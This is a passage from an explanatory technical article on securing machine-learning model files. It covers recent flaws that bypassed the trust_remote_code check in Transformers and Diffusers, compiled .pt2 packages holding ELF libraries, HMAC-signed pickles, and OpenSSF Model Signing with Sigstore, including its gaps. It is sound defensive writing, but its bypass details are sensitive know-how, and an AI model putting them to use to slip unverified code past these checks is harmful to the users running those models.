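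Far fewer machines were probably at risk. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* reports the flaw only in versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, on machines that also had the optional package. The official record, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 and doesn't mention the package. Pluto's account is probably more accurate because it is more specific about where the vulnerable code came from.

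In Diffusers, a program can take a model from one repository and the Python code that controls it from another. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains that the library's `trust_remote_code` check inspected the list of files in the first repository even when the code came from the second. If the model was already on the user's disk, the library skipped both the download and the check. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that loads this Python code, whatever its source.

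CVE-2026-45804 is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem like those in Linux's signature schemes. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Diffusers library made two separate requests to the hub and ran its check after the first. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could add unchecked code. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only the first time a user downloaded the model, but the publisher of a popular model could expect even a brief change to reach some users.

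The last flaw in the table is milder. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) confirms that Transformers still prompted the user before running the file. But the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and the library might use that copy later, during a load the user did trust.

None of these flaws depended on the format of the weights. An organisation that accepted only safetensors files would still have been exposed if it used the vulnerable versions.

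### Compiled models: an ELF library in a model package

PyTorch can also turn a whole model into machine code. According to PyTorch's *AOTInductor*, the compiler of the same name takes a model written in Python and produces a shared library for servers that don't run Python. Newer instructions save the result as a package, a single file whose name ends in `.pt2`. PyTorch's tutorial on compiling an image-recognition model lists the contents of `resnet18.pt2`, which include a generated C++ file, the shared library compiled from it, and machine code for graphics cards.

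PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* says that this packaging works only on Linux, where shared libraries are ELF files, so a `.pt2` package made this way contains the same kind of file as `libhello.so`.

A running program normally loads such a library with `dlopen`, which also runs the library's initialization functions, so code from the package can run before the model receives any input. As with a pickle, this code runs inside the program loading the model. But the processor executes it directly, so a restricted pickle loader can't control it. Pickle scanners don't examine machine code, so a clean scan doesn't show that the library is safe.

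The kernel has more control over the library than over a pickle because the library's code needs execute permission. A system that enforces IPE will refuse to map that code unless the policy allows the file. If the loader first unpacks the library into a temporary folder, the policy has to allow that copy, and approving the volume that holds the original package isn't enough.

These PyTorch packages are meant for deployment, where an organisation typically compiles a model and runs it on its own servers. Someone who downloads one from a stranger should treat it as a program, even though a name like `resnet18.pt2` is only one character different from an ordinary checkpoint's, `resnet18.pt`.

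## Signing model files

Safetensors keeps function calls out of a model's weights, but it doesn't show who made a file or whether someone has changed it since. A signature can show both if the user's software verifies it before loading the file.

### Where the signature has to be

A publisher could try to make a pickle file check its own signature. The file's first opcodes would import a verification function that the user already has and call it on the rest of the file, and the function would stop the loading if the signature didn't match. This might reveal damage from a faulty disk, but an intruder could delete those opcodes or insert another call before them, which the pickle machine would run first. PyTorch's oldest checkpoints have a similar weakness, because the loader has to run the pickle machine to read their magic number.

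The user's software, not the file, must therefore determine whether the signature is checked. The signature can still be inside the file if a program can read it without executing anything in the file. For example, the kernel reads a module's signature from after the ELF data. A PyTorch checkpoint could hold a signature as an extra entry in its ZIP archive, since opening the archive runs no pickle opcodes, and a safetensors file could hold one in its JSON header. The signature would have to cover everything except its own bytes. TrustedPickle, an early Python module for signed pickle files, can also verify where the data came from before unpickling it.

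The other choice is a detached signature, stored in a separate file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and IBM, recommends this because a built-in signature would require changes to a growing number of model formats. A detached signature works the same way for pickle, safetensors and GGUF, and doesn't change the model's bytes. But an intruder can delete it, so the user's software also needs a rule for models that arrive without one.

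### Signing pickles with a shared key

Python's documentation suggests keyed hashes for pickle data, using the standard library's `hmac` module. Python's developers added this advice in *bpo-37977*, a change that made the warning about pickle blunter. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives the same advice for serialized data that crosses a trust boundary, such as data that one organisation sends to another.

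PyMOTW, a series of Python examples, shows how to check a pickle before loading it. The writer computes a keyed hash of each pickle and sends it with the data. The reader computes the hash again with the same key and calls `pickle.loads` only if the two match. In the sample run, the hashes for the second pickle differ, so the program prints a warning and doesn't load the object.

It is easy to combine a secret key with a file in an insecure way. *Securing 'pickle'* (Cole, 2003) quotes one Python programmer who suggests using MD5 to hash the key followed by the pickle, and another, Paul Rubin, who warns that this permits an "appending" attack. MD5 processes its input block by block, and its output is its final internal state. Someone who knows the output can continue from that state and compute a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the key. HMAC prevents this by mixing the key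 in again in a second round of hashing.

Bytes appended to a plain pickle would come after `STOP`, so the pickle machine would ignore them. A PyTorch checkpoint lacks this protection because it is a ZIP archive, which has its index at the end.

An ordinary comparison of two hashes may stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker who can submit many guesses and time the replies might work out the correct hash piece by piece. PyMOTW's *hmac* recommends Python's `compare_digest`, whose running time doesn't reveal where the hashes differ.

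The requests-cache library, which stores web pages so that a program needn't download them twice, has an option to sign its own pickles this way. According to requests-cache's *Pickle Vulnerabilities*, the user creates the key, and the library raises an error if someone has changed the data.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the main standard for signing public downloads, where a shared key can't be used. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led its development. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the `model-signing` software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the software's signature format as a standard.

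Suppose a laboratory publishes a folder with three files: `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` (which tells the software how to split text into pieces for the model) and `weights.pkl`, the 64-byte `OrderedDict` pickle. To sign the folder, the software takes four steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file. It can divide a very large file into pieces and hash those separately.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
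3. It signs the manifest. The manifest and signature go into an envelope, a small standard format that keeps the two together.
4. It adds the information that a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. This is a JSON file, named `model.sig` by default.

The manifest for the example might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits:

| Path | Hash |
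|---|---|
| `config.json` | `5d2a91c4` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `8e07b3f6` |
| `weights.pkl` | `1c94e0aa` |

The user's copy of the software then verifies the signature on the manifest and checks who signed it. If both checks pass, it hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. No program should load `weights.pkl` until this comparison succeeds.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the standard doesn't give each file its own signature. If it did, someone could combine the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would be valid even though the laboratory never published that combination. The standard prevents this by hashing each file separately and covering all the hashes with one signature. When a folder holds the same weights as both pickle and safetensors, the separate hashes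 also let a user who needs only the safetensors copy verify it without hashing the pickle copy.

Most of the work in signing or verifying a large model is hashing its files. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time hashing adds when a server fetches a model before it starts answering requests. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading everything again after the download added as much as 53%.

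### Keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. That choice determines what the publisher must protect and what the user must know in advance.

| Method | What the publisher protects | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | A private key | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key | A certification authority to trust |
| Sigstore | A login, such as a GitHub account | The account's name and who runs the login service |

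Signing with a plain key pair is the simplest method and needs no outside service, but the publisher must get the public key to every user securely and replace it everywhere if someone steals the private key. Certificates suit a company that already runs its own certificate authority. With either method, the private key can be kept on a hardware device to prevent copying.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes the need for a long-lived key because, according to Google (2025), the average developer wouldn't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explain that the publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys for each signing. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certification authority issues a certificate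 that links the new public key to that account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

The signature and certificate then go into a public log whose entries cannot be changed or deleted. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid, so users can verify the model years later. An automated build system can also sign, using an identity such as the address of the GitHub file that defines the build.

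The log also lets publishers find signatures that they didn't authorise. Its design follows Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates created after intruders broke into the Dutch certification authority DigiNotar in 2011. If an employee signs an unapproved model under the laboratory's identity, the signature is valid, but the laboratory can see the entry and warn its users. This works only if someone at the laboratory monitors the log for its identity, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to do.

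Meiklejohn and colleagues hope the log will also assure users that they are getting the same version of a model as everyone else, not one made specially for them. The user's software checks a proof that a signature is in the log. That proof doesn't rule out a second signature on different files labelled as the same version, so someone still has to search the log for one. Signatures made with plain keys or ordinary certificates have no log entry, so a publisher may never find out about a false one.

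### Four versions of a three-file model

Suppose the laboratory signs its folder with Sigstore as `release@lab.example`, through Google's login service. A user downloads the folder and sets the verification software to accept only signatures from that identity and login service. The table shows what happens with four altered or harmful versions of the folder.

| What happened | Signature on the manifest | Signer | Files | Result |
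|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a byte of `weights.pkl` | Valid | As expected | One differs | Rejected |
| Someone added `helper.py` | Valid | As expected | One too many | Rejected |
| An intruder replaced `weights.pkl` and signed the folder again | Valid | Someone else | All match | Rejected |
| The laboratory itself signed a harmful `weights.pkl` | Valid | As expected | All match | Accepted |

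The signature on the manifest is valid in every row, so software that checked only the signature would accept all four folders.

The byte at position 48 of the pickle holds the number 1 for `weight`. If an intruder changes it to 2, the file still loads without an error, but the model has a wrong weight. The verification software computes a hash for `weights.pkl` that differs from the one in the manifest, and stops. The intruder could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the manifest's signature would fail. Deleting a file also makes verification fail. When Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite language model and then deleted its `config.json`, the software reported a "Signature mismatch".

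These checks don't cover files that the signer or the user tells the software to ignore. By default, it ignores the files that the version-control program Git uses for its own records. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* also ignores `README.md`. That is harmless for a text that people read, but if a user ignored `weights.pkl`, the check would not detect the changed byte.

Whether verification catches an added file depends on a setting. NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, strict verification should fail if a folder contains unsigned additions, but the option `--ignore-unsigned-files` permits them. NVIDIA recommends strict verification unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned files.

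An extra file such as `helper.py` may have no effect, because the signed `config.json` can't point to it unless it already did when it was signed. But some loaders look for weights under several file names and load the first they find. With the option on, they could load an added weights file instead of the signed one, even though the signed file is unchanged.

Anyone with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate, so an intruder's signature on a model folder is as valid as a laboratory's. The software rejects the intruder's folder only because the certificate contains a different account from the one the user expects. The user has to supply the expected account and its login service for every Sigstore verification. The software's developers set a default method for signing but not for verification, because there are "no sensible defaults".

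The check works only if the user knows the signer's correct identity. Someone who copies the expected identity from the intruder's download page will accept the intruder's model. Sigstore's general signing tool also accepts a pattern in place of an exact identity, and a pattern that is too broad will match signers the user doesn't trust.

With a plain key, the intruder's signature fails verification against the laboratory's public key. The result is less certain with certificates, because NVIDIA's instructions specify a certificate to trust but not an individual signer. If a company used one certificate authority for all its departments, the software would presumably accept a signature from any of them.

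No signature-checking setting catches a harmful file signed by the laboratory that made it, because the laboratory did approve exactly those bytes. NVIDIA gives the same warning about agent skills: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The user needs a separate defence, such as a restricted loader. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that organisations could also ban pickle files in their rules for accepting models, whoever signed them.

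Signing only part of a release leaves another gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files around them. The attack it describes uses those unsigned files. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when running the model, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs. In the example, if a laboratory signed only `weights.pkl`, anyone could edit `config.json` without invalidating the signature.

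### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge, and the catalog's command-line tool lists whether each model has a signed version, which suggests that unsigned models remain available.

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's NIM software for running models automatically compares checksums after a download, but users must verify the signature themselves. The user finds out which version of the model NIM uses, downloads that version and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs `model_signing`. This verifies a second copy of the model, not the one NIM downloaded. The certificate also comes from an NGC server, so an intruder who controlled the servers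 could replace the model, signature and certificate together, unless the user had saved the certificate earlier.

Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, so publishers don't have to do anything new. Kaggle also displays the result of its own verification. The article says OMS is integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment, so it doesn't show that Kaggle signs all its models today.

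Signing a model at upload protects it against later tampering. It doesn't help if an intruder uploads a model with a stolen password, because the hub will sign that model too.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and subject to breaking changes. Its instructions give the signer's exact identity, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, which users need in order to reject signatures from anyone else.

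Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes to a repository with GPG, an older system in which people manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. The Python Package Index, where programmers publish Python libraries, also offered optional signatures, but few people used them and many were impossible to verify. The index dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, the main site for Java libraries, requires a signature on every package. A hub can therefore get every publisher to sign by requiring signatures, but that doesn't make anyone verify them.

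No common loader or large model hub is publicly known to refuse unsigned models by default. `torch.load` and the safetensors library don't check for a signature. When Sigstore announced the first version of its model-signing software, it hoped that PyTorch would one day sign models automatically when saving them and that hubs would verify them on upload.

The closest thing to enforcement is in Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many computers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies a model before the program that serves it starts. An administrator has to install it and mark the programs it should cover. Kliukovkin describes enforcement elsewhere as manual. Administrators can set Kubernetes to reject unsigned program packages, but this check happens before the program downloads its model, so a verified program may still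 load unverified weights. Kliukovkin has proposed adding OMS verification to the download step of KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that people have paid much attention to what goes into training a model and too little to whether the published files are the ones its makers meant to publish. A dishonest employee of a model hub or anyone who got a publisher's password could replace a model. In 2023, researchers found 1,681 Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, that their owners had accidentally made public. Some publishers can change hundreds of models with their token. A user could detect a replacement with a signature from outside the hub, even if the replacement came from the publisher's real account.

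Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the most reasonable opposing view to be that signing may not be the most urgent problem, the tools may still be changing too fast, and the overhead may be too high. They answer that their own software keeps the overhead low and that hubs can adopt signing without changes to PyTorch and other frameworks. Kliukovkin's measurements support them on computing time, at least for software that hashes during the download. The demand on people's time is harder to dismiss, given how few publishers used the signatures that Hugging Face already offered.

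Recent attacks give some reason to doubt that signing is urgent. The people behind the five malicious GGUF models and the false Llama model of November 2026 uploaded them from their own accounts and could have signed them too. A user who expected Meta's signature would have rejected the false Llama, but only if Meta signed its models and the user knew Meta's signing identity. The ByteDance case is a better argument for signing because an intern at the company reportedly tampered with checkpoints during training. The training system could have detected this if it had signed each checkpoint when saving it and verified the signature before loading it, provided the intern had no access to the signing identity.

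The Coalition for Secure AI is more optimistic. It says signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a hub could alter a model, but this is true only for users who verify signatures and reject unsigned models. It also says signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. This seems wrong, because if a signed model turns out to be harmful, the signature is good evidence that the producer released it.

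### Stolen keys and stolen accounts

If a signing key leaks, an attacker can use it to sign anything until users learn to stop trusting it. Sigstore's short-lived certificates avoid this, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's Google or GitHub account can obtain new ones. The publisher's security therefore depends on that account, the login service, and Sigstore's certificate authority. Sigstore's public log helps a publisher who monitors it discover the theft, but by then users may already have verified and accepted a model the attacker signed.

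In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders got their code into the company's build process, and the company signed the finished product itself. The intruders didn't need the signing key, although the Coalition for Secure AI gives the attack as an example of a leaked key. An intruder in a laboratory's training system could do the same with a model, which is why the coalition wants producers to sign models as early as possible and again on publication. A difference between the two manifests would then reveal a change made in between.

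### Changes after the check

A model file can change between verification and loading, just as a Linux program can change on disk before the kernel rereads its pages. In Kliukovkin's design, one program downloads and verifies the model, then leaves it in a folder for the program that serves it. Another program with write access to the folder could replace `weights.pkl` before it is loaded. If the serving program crashes and restarts, it reads the folder again without repeating the check. The design gives the serving program read-only access, which reduces the risk but doesn't stop other programs from changing the file.

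The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk into memory. That shortens the gap between the check and the load but requires reading the whole model again, which Kliukovkin found to be the slower option. A user with a small model can avoid the gap by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading that copy. For a 140 GB model, a read-only volume under dm-verity is more practical, because the kernel checks each block as it reads it.

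### Old versions and adapted copies

A model's signature stays valid after the publisher releases a better version. Suppose the laboratory discovers that its January model contains a harmful file and publishes a corrected model in February. An intruder who controls the hub can keep offering the January folder, and the software will accept it because the signer is right and the hashes match. The log records when the model was signed, but not that the laboratory has withdrawn it.

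One remedy is digest pinning, which Kliukovkin's proposal includes. The user records the hash of the approved release's manifest, and the software refuses any other manifest, even one from the same signer. Someone has to update the hash for each new release. Pinning also works for unsigned models if the user gets the hash from a source they trust.

When an independent developer adapts a laboratory's model by storing its weights with less precision, the laboratory's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses this problem for reduced-precision models. The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever adapts a model should sign the result, and it envisages a chain of signatures leading back to the original. The developer's signature identifies the developer and can also cover a statement that the file came from the laboratory's model, but the user has to trust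 the developer that the statement is true.
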